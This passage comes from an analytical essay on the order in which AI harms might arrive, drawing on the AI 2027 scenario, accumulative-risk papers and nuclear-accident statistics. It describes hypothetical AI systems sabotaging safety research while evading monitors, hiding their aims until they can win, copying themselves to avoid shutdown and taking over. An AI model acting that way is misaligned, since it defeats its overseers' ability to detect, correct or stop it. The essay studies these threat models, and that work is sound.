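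The order also depends on which event counts as the catastrophe. If the deaths are the catastrophe, it comes last, two years after the job losses. But existential catastrophe includes the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's point of no return came in late 2027. By that definition, the catastrophe comes before most of the unemployment, and nobody outside the company has seen it happen. The AI then spends 2028 and 2029 building robots and factories so that it can survive without people.

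Agent-4 never tries to escape, which removes the most obvious warning. Lifland says this is because an escaped AI would have little computing power, since the leading companies control most of the suitable chips, and would be more likely to be noticed the more it spread. An AI that stays can shape its successor and gain influence over the company and then the government, as both come to depend on its advice. OpenBrain still catches Agent-4, after monitors find that adding random noise to copies of it makes them better at some safety research, as though the noise had interfered with deliberate sabotage. Probes of its internal activity also detect a suspicious amount of thought about deception and takeover. But each sign has an innocent explanation, and the Chinese competitor is two months behind.

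All this happens within a year because AI does the research. To get from an AI that outdoes the best programmers to one that outdoes the best AI researchers, the authors estimated that humans alone would need about 3.5 years, or 42 months. They assumed that AI would multiply the speed of research by 5 at the start of that stretch and by 25 at the end, growing exponentially in between. If *x* is the fraction of the work already done, the time needed is

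42 × ∫₀¹ d*x* / (5 × 5^*x*) ≈ 4.2 months.

If the multiplier stayed at 2, the same step would take 21 months. Competitors would have time to start selling similar models, and the effects of those models on jobs and security would begin to show before anything much stronger existed. The strongest objection to the scenario is therefore that research may not speed up enough for one company to get far ahead of its competitors.

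The *AI 2027* team has changed its forecasts several times. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but that this median had moved later by publication. According to a later note in *AI 2027*, the team's medians at publication ranged from 2028 to 2035. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports an update that moved autonomous coding to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo then moved his median for the "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The "automated coder" is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

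The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) judges that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The update also lowers the estimated probability of very fast progress after the coder arrives, because its model now includes the time a company needs to train a new AI before better methods take effect. Its forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

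Two of their wrong predictions affect the politics of the story. They had expected China to merge its leading AI projects by mid-2026, but found no sign that it had. Fear of China decides the committee's vote, so a less determined rival might have changed the result. Their largest error was about public concern over AI, which hadn't risen at all in the survey they had chosen, though they thought the subject had become much more prominent. With less public concern, the committee would face less pressure to stop.

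Other objections would apply even if the dates were right. The scenario has one leading company, and Lifland's interviewer on AXRP suggested that an AI would gain less by capturing one of three equal companies. Lifland agreed that this would matter and that the other companies' AIs could watch for rogue systems, but he still expected small leads to widen as AI became very capable. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) objects to the ending, in which the AI gains extraordinary powers while humanity defends itself with roughly the tools it has today. If people also had advanced AI to detect and treat infections, the biological attack might fail. But this objection only helps if the defenders' AI is on their side, and in the scenario the systems people rely on for advice and protection have turned against them.

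### Training comes before use

Stephen Clare, who writes about global risks, divides AI development into three stages, and the risks he links to them run in the reverse of the usual order. The first stage is training, when a system may acquire goals its developers didn't intend. The second is deployment, when people get access to the system and can misuse it. The third is diffusion, when the technology spreads through the economy and companies and armies may hand over so many decisions to AI that nobody can follow or reverse them. Competition adds to the danger at every stage, for example by giving companies a reason to cut testing short.

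On this model, a takeover could happen before the public had access to the system, and social disruption would come last. But this order applies to each AI system separately, and companies build one after another. Employers may still be adopting an older system when a developer trains a far stronger one. As in Hammond's argument, whether a takeover would come before social disruption then depends on whether AI improves faster than employers adopt it.

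Clare thinks the risks will almost certainly not arrive in sequence. He writes that catastrophic misuse could come before catastrophic misalignment if weaker systems are enough to cause it, and that several kinds of harm could arrive together. His stages are more useful for showing why some harms can occur so soon than for predicting their order. Harm from a misaligned system can begin during training, so a company that tests its models only just before release may test too late.

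### Safety measures that postpone failure

A rock climber is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb to a height from which the fall could kill her, so the kind thing is to refuse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that efforts to make AI safe may be like the chalk. The three philosophers use four premises:

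1. AI will at some point have a safety failure.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we shouldn't take the safety measures. The philosophers present this as a puzzle, in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to a very implausible conclusion. They ask which premise readers would give up. They define a failure as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.

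The first three premises are enough to support a claim about the order of harms, even if one rejects the conclusion. Suppose the damage a failure would cause doubles every year, and without safety measures the first failure would kill 10,000 people. If safety measures delay it by seven years, it kills 10,000 × 2⁷, or 1.28 million. The world goes straight from no failures of this kind to a catastrophe because the precautions worked for a while. The argument doesn't apply to all precautions. Sterilising surgical instruments, for instance, doesn't make them more dangerous later.

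Cappelen and colleagues argue that safety cannot be relied on to improve faster than the danger grows, because it always depends on fallible people, rules and equipment. They add that near-perfect safety requires increasingly fine control, whereas great damage can happen without any. Even if AI became equally good at protecting people and at harming them, the balance would fluctuate, and later lapses in safety would do more damage.

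A more serious difficulty is that other failures may follow the first. The philosophers imagine a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, and then a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should do so, although the first successful attack would then be on the town and 15 times as deadly. Cappelen and colleagues accept this for the terrorist, but reply that a small AI disaster might lead to precautions that prevent a larger one.

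That reply assumes that people learn from small disasters, which Branwen, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt. If people would ignore or misread a small failure, allowing it would kill people without any benefit. The case against safety measures is therefore strongest where people heed warnings, but there it may be more sensible to learn from near misses and laboratory tests before 10,000 people die.

### Chances to stop

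One reply that Cappelen and colleagues leave for others to examine is that people could decide not to build very powerful AI. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assess a version of this reply, which they call the "checkpoints for intervention" argument and reconstruct from remarks by well-known sceptics. The psychologist Steven Pinker, for example, wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful computer is "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, then at Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn the computers off, though by 2023 he was warning of existential risk.

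According to the argument, superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after people had passed several points at which they could stop it. They would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and then fail to shut it down. People could intervene without any earlier harm, since a government could refuse to allow a dangerous system before seeing an accident. But they would have to recognise each point when they reached it.

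Swoboda and colleagues find the four later checkpoints unconvincing. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it and hack into the weapons it had been denied. It could also copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. They think the decision whether to build it is a more promising checkpoint, but see two obstacles. Developers may not realise that a system will be dangerous, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly and tools for looking inside a model can mislead. Competitors must also agree to stop, and no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, proposed in 2023. The committee in *AI 2027* faces both obstacles, since the evidence against Agent-4 is inconclusive and a rival is close behind.

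The assessment of the later checkpoints is persuasive for an AI that has all these abilities from the start, but less so for one that could attempt a takeover but would probably fail. People could still shut such a system down, and the attempt would give them a reason to. The value of the later checkpoints therefore depends on how long AI stays at that intermediate level and whether systems at that level reveal themselves.

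## Arguments that catastrophe is built from the earlier harms

The AI systems in *AI 2027* cause a catastrophe largely through their own abilities. On another view, a catastrophe would not require such capable AI. Security breaches, job losses and false information would weaken society until it could no longer withstand a shock that it could have survived before. These harms would come first because they cause the catastrophe.

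Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) made an early version of this argument in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, which considered the AI of that time and the following decade. A "risk factor" makes an existential catastrophe more likely without having to be one itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could push them to build or use more dangerous weapons. Rivalry over AI might likewise make governments less willing to cooperate and divert money from dealing with other dangers. The catastrophe itself could then be a nuclear war or a pandemic in which AI played no direct part, so a list of catastrophes caused by AI might leave it out.

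### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis is that superintelligent AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event that leads to human extinction or irreversible decline. The accumulative hypothesis is that a series of less severe disruptions gradually weakens society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". She compares the build-up to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which does almost nothing by itself.

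She develops the contrast through systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. She treats the world as a network of subsystems and focuses on the economic, political and military ones. A disturbance in one subsystem spreads to others and grows through feedback. For example, a government uses AI to watch its citizens, they resist, and it responds with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. At a critical threshold, one more small disturbance can suddenly push the whole network into a different state.

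A superintelligence could by itself disturb every subsystem, with nothing to counteract it. On the accumulative pathway, many ordinary AI systems each disturb a few subsystems, and their effects combine. Society can correct the early disturbances but becomes less able to correct later ones as they accumulate.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Surveillance is so common that people censor themselves. Criminals break into household devices such as smart refrigerators, and networks of hijacked devices have become able to attack power grids. The collapse then goes as follows:

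1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents, and billions of people lose electricity.
2. Financial markets, which AI had already made unstable, crash.
3. The economic losses lead to protests and riots.
4. Years of propaganda have taught people to distrust one another and their institutions, which makes it harder to restore order.
5. AI systems make more errors in the disrupted conditions, and these errors spread to healthcare and communications.
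6. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The earlier harms contribute at almost every step. People might have cooperated to repair the damage if there had been no propaganda, and the blackout might not have caused a crash if the markets had been stable.

In this scenario, small break-ins and social disruption build up together over the years, until a much larger security failure sets off the collapse. The scenario therefore supports the usual order of harms in putting catastrophe last, but it gives no reason to expect security failures before social disruption.

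The trigger is also too large for the scenario to be a good test of the hypothesis. Kasirzadeh writes that a "modest perturbation" could bring down a fragile society, but a blackout across three continents would be a disaster for a healthy one too. To show that the earlier harms made the difference, she would have to compare the scenario with the same attack on a society that hadn't suffered them.

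She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to Covid-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Covid is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, because most of the disrupted economies recovered. The pandemic killed millions of people, so it meets the threshold of a million deaths for a catastrophe. Her argument is therefore stronger for an accumulative catastrophe than for an existential one.

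### How harms make each other worse

Adam Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, gives a more detailed account of why the harms should combine. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, divides the argument into three claims:

1. AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment.
2. These harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
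3. The combined harm will be large enough to "cause or constitute" an existential catastrophe.

Suppose cyberattacks alone would cost a country $10 billion and disinformation alone $5 billion. If false reports lead people to ignore emergency instructions after an attack, the two together might cost $40 billion, of which $25 billion would come from their interaction.

Bales expects such interactions mainly because some harms reduce society's ability to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality can produce a group of people who see no way into the elite and try to overthrow it, and the conflict weakens the state. Repeated attacks use up money and staff, as Covid did in Britain's health service. Rich people can pay for private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power to act may notice the damage least. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problem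 is.

*Disempowerment spirals*, an essay on how complex systems fail, describes the same process in a city that falls under the control of organised crime. The criminals intimidate witnesses and corrupt the police, which makes the city less able to stop them, so they grow stronger and weaken it further. The essay extends this pattern to most existential risks, including AI takeover, though its authors admit they have no tight argument for this.

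The phrase "cause or constitute" covers two relations between the early harms and the catastrophe. If a weakened society fails to stop an AI takeover, the early harms have helped cause a separate event. But Bales also describes a future in which AI's benefits go to a few people, companies or countries, who use surveillance and automated armies to keep their power permanently. In that case, a social disruption grows into the catastrophe, and it comes first only in the sense that its milder stages come before its severe ones.

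Bales also points out that an AI would need less ability to take over a society that had already handed most decisions to AI and could no longer organise resistance. This changes the argument from capability thresholds, in which Carlini placed existential catastrophe at the far end of his scale because it requires the most capable AI. If Bales is right, the threshold for takeover would fall as the lesser harms accumulated. For example, if an AI needed a capability score of 90 to take over a healthy society but only 70 to take over a badly weakened one, and its score rose by 5 a year, the earlier harms would bring the takeover forward by four years.

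Bales does not claim that this is inevitable, or even more likely than not. He compares his work to NASA's studies of how a space mission could fail, which do not show that it will. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world at first, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI pursues its goals without limit. These assumptions exclude fast routes to catastrophe like the one in *AI 2027*, so his argument cannot show that the slow route is more likely.

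He also leaves out most of what could go well. He concedes in footnotes that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation, which would reduce other harms, and that a series of crises might make people more wary of takeover. He expects the damaging interactions to outweigh the helpful ones in the scenarios he studies, but he chose those scenarios because things go badly in them. He shows how lesser harms could lead to a catastrophe, but he doesn't try to say how often they would do so, compared with how often they would prompt people to protect themselves.

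### Losing influence without a crisis

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route to existential catastrophe that requires no collapse at all. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The economy, culture and the state serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.
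2. As AI becomes better or cheaper than people at these roles, competition pushes organisations to use it.
3. Organisations that no longer need people have less reason to give them what they want, and voting and consumer choice lose much of their force.
4. A loss of influence in one area leads to losses in the others, because economic power shapes politics and culture, and culture affects how people vote and spend.
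5. Eventually people can no longer regain control, and humanity has permanently lost its influence over its own future.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes loss of control at the scale of humanity as the build-up of many local decisions to delegate to AI, which are often rational for those who make them. A bank that lets AI approve its loans may serve its customers better, but if every bank, court and ministry hands its decisions to AI in the same way, people may no longer be able to change how the whole system works. This argument does not require an AI that seeks power, a sudden jump in AI's abilities or an obvious mistake by anyone.

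Competition could also favour work that reflects human values less well. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, considers teams of humans and AI whose output differs from what humans alone would produce. If such teams are more efficient, they will displace purely human ones, and more economically and culturally important work will drift away from human values.

Gradual disempowerment could leave every institution in place, unlike the collapse of states that Hammond fears. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative account set around 2049, elections still take place, but the representatives approve whatever the algorithms recommend. No security failure has to come first, and the result could be an existential catastrophe without reaching the threshold of a million deaths. Chin models a deadlier version, in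 which people lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford to survive. Chin adds that this would be hard to prevent by restricting what AI can do, because people want the abilities that displace workers.

Without a triggering event, the onset of disempowerment is very hard to date. Suppose people can reverse all of society's important decisions today, and the share they can reverse falls by two percentage points a year. Disempowerment begins in 25 years if the threshold is 50%, but in 40 years if it is 20%. An engineered pandemic might pass one million deaths and then two million within weeks, so the choice of threshold would hardly affect its date. There is also no agreed way to measure the share of reversible decisions, and Kulveit and colleagues list measurement and tipping points among the open questions. People might learn that the loss was permanent only when they tried to reverse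 it and failed.

Slow harms are hard to recognise as they happen. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, note that a dangerous answer from a chatbot leaves a record that someone can inspect, while a gradual change in a user's judgement may leave none. Causes are also hard to separate, because a person who becomes isolated while using a chatbot may have turned to it because they were already lonely. Li and colleagues add that repeated use is not harmful in itself, and that a later response can correct an earlier mistake. Increased use of AI, even if the argument predicts it, therefore doesn't show that people are losing influence.

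### Erosion or adaptation

Small shocks can also make a society stronger. A hospital that has suffered one cyberattack may back up its records and practise working without computers, so that the next attack does less damage. If most lesser harms have this effect, they make a catastrophe less likely.

Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues neglect this possibility. He finds that the feedbacks in their scenarios only make the danger worse, while people do little to resist. Workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers destroyed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to obtain rules on the use of AI. The professionals whose jobs AI threatens may be better able to organise than the textile workers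 were.

His examples show that people resist but not that they succeed, and he says himself that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues expect that security forces equipped with AI could hold off a revolt, which would remove one of the main ways people have forced governments to listen. Jedlička also warns against survivorship bias, arguing that although societies have often corrected themselves in time, they may not do so with an AI more capable than they are.

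Resistance to AI could also be a form of social disruption. Jedlička thinks the expectation of superintelligence might set off a political upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology exists. The diffusion lag would then be negative, because the harm would come before the capability people feared. Such an upheaval might stop the development of dangerous AI or weaken the governments that were supposed to control it.

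Kasirzadeh allows for recoveries. In her diagram of the accumulative pathway, a zigzag line shows society partly recovering from some disruptions while becoming more fragile overall. But she leaves the values of the critical thresholds to later work, and she says it is still uncertain which early signs would show that society can no longer contain the damage. Without those values, her hypothesis is compatible with almost any history short of the catastrophe, because a supporter can say that any recovery is temporary and that any quiet decade came before the threshold.

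Counting incidents cannot settle whether earlier harms build toward catastrophe. Suppose two countries can each absorb a shock of up to 100 units, and each suffers a shock of 30 every year. Each shock lowers the first country's capacity by 10, while people in the second learn from each shock and raise its capacity by 5. After eight years, both countries have had eight shocks and no collapse. But the first country's capacity has fallen to 20, so the ninth shock destroys it, while the second can now absorb 140.

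Researchers could distinguish them earlier by measuring what happens after each shock. Erosion predicts that attacks of similar strength will do more damage over time and that recovery will take longer. The accumulative hypothesis would be less plausible if AI-enabled attacks and job losses both grew for a decade while power companies and hospitals restored service faster after comparable attacks, and governments responded to each new problem at least as well as to the last. Evidence against it could also come from a catastrophe. If an engineered pandemic killed as large a share of people in countries with few earlier AI harms as in similar countries with many, the earlier harms probably did little to cause the deaths.

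Faster recovery would be weaker evidence about the risk of gradual disempowerment, because people adapt most readily to harms they can see. A country could become very good at handling cyberattacks and still lose control of its institutions. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes governments that keep sending emergency relief to industries that visibly collapse, while people's part in the economy shrinks unnoticed.

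Evidence against gradual disempowerment would have to show that people were keeping their influence. For instance, voters might make their government stop using AI in welfare decisions, even though the change costs money and the companies that supply the AI oppose it. If people in countries where AI already did most of the work kept winning such disputes as often as before, the third step of Kulveit and colleagues' argument would be wrong. A few victories while AI does only a little of the work would prove much less, since the argument expects people to keep their influence as long as institutions need them.

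## How a claim about order can be tested

The arguments about order depend on how often each kind of harm happens, how soon it follows the capability behind it, and whether large harms have smaller versions. Simple arithmetic shows how far each could settle the question of order. The rates, dates and probabilities below are illustrative unless a named source is given, and none is an estimate of the real risk.

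### Frequent harms usually come first

Suppose harms of type A happen at random at a constant average rate of *a* per year, and harms of type B happen independently at a rate of *b*. The chance that the first A comes before the first B is

P(A before B) = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

If A is three times as frequent as B, it comes first three times out of four. For three types of harm, the same reasoning applies twice. Take illustrative yearly rates of 1 for security failures, 0.3 for social disruption and 0.03 for catastrophe. The chance of the usual order is the chance that a security failure comes before the other two, multiplied by the chance that social disruption then comes before catastrophe:

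1 / 1.33 × 0.3 / 0.33 ≈ 0.752 × 0.909 ≈ 68%.

Security failures are 33 times as frequent as catastrophes in this example, yet the usual order fails almost a third of the time.

| Order | Chance (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Security failure, social disruption, catastrophe | 68.4% |
| Social disruption, security failure, catastrophe | 21.9% |
| Security failure, catastrophe, social disruption | 6.8% |
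| Catastrophe, security failure, social disruption | 1.7% |
| Social disruption, catastrophe, security failure | 0.7% |
| Catastrophe, social disruption, security failure | 0.5% |

Most of the exceptions only swap the first two harms. Catastrophe comes last about 90% of the time, so claiming only that it comes last is much safer than claiming the full order.

Real rates will change as AI improves. If all three rise by the same factor, every harm comes sooner but the chances in the table stay the same. Faster progress makes catastrophe more likely to come early in the order only if it raises the rate of catastrophe by a larger factor than the other two rates. If the rate of catastrophe rose tenfold to 0.3 and the others did not change, the chance of the usual order would drop to 31%.

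The harms may not be independent either. Suppose social disruption triples the rate of catastrophe, as a supporter of the accumulative pathway might expect. Catastrophe then tends to follow disruption sooner, but the chance of the usual order is still 68%, because the rate changes only once disruption has come before catastrophe. Seeing the harms arrive in that order would therefore not be evidence that one caused the next.

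### A shorter lag can reverse the order

A constant rate describes break-ins better than mass unemployment, which builds up after a capability arrives. For slow harms, it is easier to estimate a date by adding the diffusion lag to the date the capability arrives. Harm A comes before harm B if A's capability arrives earlier than B's by more than A's extra lag.

Suppose that AI able to do most office work arrives in 2028, AI able to help a small group design a pandemic pathogen arrives in 2030, and someone uses it a year later.

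| | Capability | Lag | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 2030 | 1 year | 2031 |
| Social disruption, slow adoption | 2028 | 5 years | 2033 |
| Social disruption, fast adoption | 2028 | 2 years | 2030 |

Cutting the lag from five years to two moves social disruption from after the catastrophe to before it, even though AI develops at the same pace in both cases. The order switches at a lag of three years. If any lag between one and six years were equally likely, the chance of disruption coming first would be 40%. Evidence about how quickly earlier technologies spread can narrow the range of plausible lags.

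### Small events before large ones

People who expect a warning before a catastrophe often assume that large disasters are bigger versions of common small ones. Many kinds of loss roughly follow a power law, in which an event that passes one threshold has a *k*^(−α) chance of also passing one *k* times higher. If α is 1, the chance of passing a threshold 100 times higher is 1%. If the sizes of events are independent, an average of 99 smaller events come before the first large one. But there is a 50% chance that a large event occurs within the first 69 events, and a 1% chance that the first event is large.

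The number of warnings depends heavily on the exponent. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) estimated the cost of 174 accidents at nuclear facilities between 1946 and 2014. For accidents after 1980 that cost more than $20 million, they found an exponent of about 0.55. With that exponent, an accident that passes one cost threshold has about an 8% chance of passing another 100 times higher, so on average only about 12 smaller accidents would come before one that large. The 2011 Fukushima disaster accounts for almost 60% of the cost of all 174 accidents.

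Now suppose that a fifth of the risk of catastrophe comes from a mechanism with no small versions. An AI system that hides its aims until it can win, as in Hubinger's argument, would be one. If the rest of the risk follows the power law with an exponent of 1, the chance that the first catastrophe has no precursor of its own kind is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01 ≈ 21%.

Small events of the other kind would still happen, on average about 79 times before the first catastrophe. People could learn from all of these minor AI incidents and still have seen nothing like the disaster that followed.

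Researchers disagree about whether the largest nuclear accidents arise differently from smaller ones. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) finds that one power law fits losses of very different sizes, and treats this as evidence that they have common structural causes. If so, small accidents reveal something about large ones. Wheatley and colleagues find instead that the largest releases of radiation don't fit the pattern of the smaller ones, and suggest that some accidents enter a separate "runaway disaster" regime. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) supports their finding with a further statistical test, though the shape of the data makes the test less powerful for accident costs. Very large accidents are so rare that it is hard to tell which view is right. There have been no AI catastrophes, so nobody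 can determine from past incidents how much of the risk comes from harms that have no smaller versions.

The nuclear data also bear on the puzzle that Cappelen and colleagues raised about safety measures. Wheatley and colleagues found that the typical accident on their list cost $283 million before 1980 and $77 million afterwards, but that the rare extreme losses became larger. They ask whether better safety after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 suppressed small accidents but led to occasional larger ones. It may have, but plants also began to report more small events, which would lower the typical cost even if safety had not improved.

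### Scoring near misses

Nuclear regulators also learn from events that damage nothing. After Three Mile Island, where part of a reactor's core melted, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a programme to measure how close other plants had come to an accident. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the method:

1. Plant operators report failures and unplanned shutdowns.
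2. Reviewers discard about 85% of the reports because they meet none of the criteria for a serious event.
3. For the rest, analysts use a model of the plant to work out the probability that the core would have been damaged, given what had already failed.
4. If that probability, or the increase in it, is at least one in a million, the event usually counts as a precursor. At one in a thousand it is a "significant" precursor.

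In 1975, for example, an engineer checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to the cables that controlled two reactors. Operators cooled both reactors safely, but the NRC estimates that the probability of core damage was 0.4.

The NRC lists 36 significant precursors in the ten years before Three Mile Island. Their probabilities of leading to an accident add up to about 0.95, which implies roughly one accident, and one happened. The close match is partly luck, because two events contribute 0.7 of the total and the NRC warns that its simpler early calculations may have exaggerated some risks. The probabilities were also a poor guide to which failure would be repeated. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The Davis-Besse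 event had a probability of one in a thousand, which only just qualifies as significant.

Counting incidents without weighting them by risk can mislead. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 accident precursors at American nuclear plants between 2015 and 2024, and two of them made up about 65% of the total risk.

To score an AI incident this way, analysts would need to know which further safeguards had to fail before it became a catastrophe. Engineers can list a reactor's pumps, valves and backup generators, but nobody has a comparable list for an AI takeover. Stix and colleagues' open questions include which incidents are likely to be warning shots, how far one can extrapolate from them, and which sequences of events lead to loss of control. The answers could greatly change the total. For example, 1,000 break-ins by AI agents would amount to 0.001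 expected catastrophes if each had a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a catastrophe, but to one expected catastrophe if each had a one-in-a-thousand chance.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to include AI harms in a forecast before there is any record of them. It warns of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of assuming that nothing worse can happen than what has happened already. In its scheme, one group writes detailed scenarios of AI disasters and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each. The idea comes from a US government exercise that asks insurers to price the damage from an imaginary car bomb, packed with radioactive caesium, on a named street corner in Atlanta. But insurers know a good deal about explosions and property prices, and much less about how an AI system might escape control, so their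 probabilities for AI scenarios would be hard to check.

### One history, recorded by survivors

The world will go through the arrival of advanced AI only once, so we will observe only one order of harms. Three harms can come in six orders, which gives a random guess a one-in-six chance of being right. If the usual order occurs, even someone who predicted it with complete certainty will have given it only six times the probability that random guessing does. A forecaster who knew the illustrative rates exactly would give the usual order a 68% chance, about four times its chance under random guessing. That forecaster would still see a different order in almost one history in three, so one failure would not prove the forecast wrong.

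Splitting the world into countries or industries gives more cases to compare, but the cases aren't independent. A bank in Korea and a hospital in France may use the same model, and the same criminals may attack both.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that past records understate the risk of events that could cause extinction, because only survivors can look back at those records. The paper is mainly about natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes. In its example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Half of all possible histories have no eruption, and 5% have an eruption with survivors. Survivors looking back would therefore find an eruption in only 5 of every 55 cases, or about 9%, although the true chance is 5.5 times as high.

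The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that people should not distrust a long record just because they could only look back on it if they survived. Suppose each eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone, and people look back over 11 periods and find one eruption. If the true chance of an eruption were 50% per period, their chance of surviving all 11 would have been about 0.14%. If it were one in 11, their chance would have been about 39%. Their survival is therefore strong evidence that eruptions are rare, and Thomas shows that this evidence cancels the bias. He also imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth from a safe distance. Unlike the people on Earth, the Martian could have seen humanity die out, but both have the same evidence about volcanoes and should reach the same estimate.

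Thomas's reply is persuasive when the record is long, but the record of advanced AI is very short. If catastrophe had a 3% chance each year, the chance of four years without one would be 89%, so surviving four years is little evidence of whether the rate is 3% or close to zero. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom went beyond the Earth's own past and used the ages of planets to put an upper limit on how often cosmic disasters could occur, but no comparable outside record exists for AI.

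Even with a perfect estimate of the rates, people could disprove a prediction that extinction would come first but could never confirm it, because nobody would survive to do so. This problem applies only to extinction, since a catastrophe that killed a million people would leave billions to record what came before it.

### Why early break-ins settle little

Evidence supports a view only so far as that view made it more likely than rival views did. Bayes' rule expresses this in terms of odds:

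odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence given view 1) / P(evidence given view 2).

The three views in dispute are that the harms arrive in turn (stepwise), that catastrophe comes without earlier harms of its kind (sudden), and that the earlier harms build up to catastrophe (accumulative). Someone who initially gives each view a one-in-three chance might assign the following illustrative probabilities to three possible observations.

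| Observation | If stepwise | If sudden | If accumulative | Belief afterwards (stepwise, sudden, accumulative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious AI-enabled break-ins by 2026 | 95% | 80% | 95% | 35%, 30%, 35% |
| Recovery from similar attacks gets slower over ten years | 20% | 20% | 70% | 18%, 18%, 64% |
| Investigators find an AI system that has long hidden a dangerous ability | 20% | 60% | 20% | 20%, 60%, 20% |

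The break-ins are only weak evidence for the stepwise view over the sudden one, because the case for a sudden catastrophe doesn't imply that criminals would ignore AI in the meantime. Many more break-ins wouldn't help much either. Ten independent observations of this strength would favour the stepwise view by a factor of 5.6, but break-ins that use the same few models are closer to one observation than to ten. Slower recovery or a hidden ability would be far more informative, because how likely they are depends much more on which view is right.

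The starting odds also matter. Thomas gives the example of a medical test that comes back negative for fewer than 1% of people with a disease. If healthy people nearly always test negative, a negative result is strong evidence of health, but a doctor who was 99.9% sure a patient was ill should still be about 91% sure afterwards. In the same way, two people with very different starting views on AI could both respond correctly to the same evidence and still disagree.

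So far, forecasters' track records don't help test a claim about order. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, forecasters' accuracy on 38 short-run questions had almost no correlation with how much existential risk they expected.

### What a claim must fix in advance

A claim about order is testable only if two people who disagree about it would agree, afterwards, on whether it came true. Its author has to settle the following points beforehand:

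- the size at which each harm counts, in deaths, money or jobs, and the region it covers
- how much AI must have contributed, so that a pandemic doesn't count merely because its makers used a chatbot to tidy their notes
- whether the date is that of onset or of the peak
- which data decide the matter, and who judges disputed cases
- how to treat an event that belongs to two classes, or two harms that begin within weeks of each other
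- a deadline, and how to score the claim if some of the harms have not happened by then
- a probability for each possible order
- whether the claim is only about sequence or also says that one harm causes the next.

The same phrase can describe very different events. "AI that resists being shut down" could mean a program that rents computers from several companies and restarts itself when one of them removes it. It could also mean a program that breaks into secure private data centres, which is much harder. If a forecaster meant the first and a critic assumed the second, they could disagree about whether the prediction had come true.

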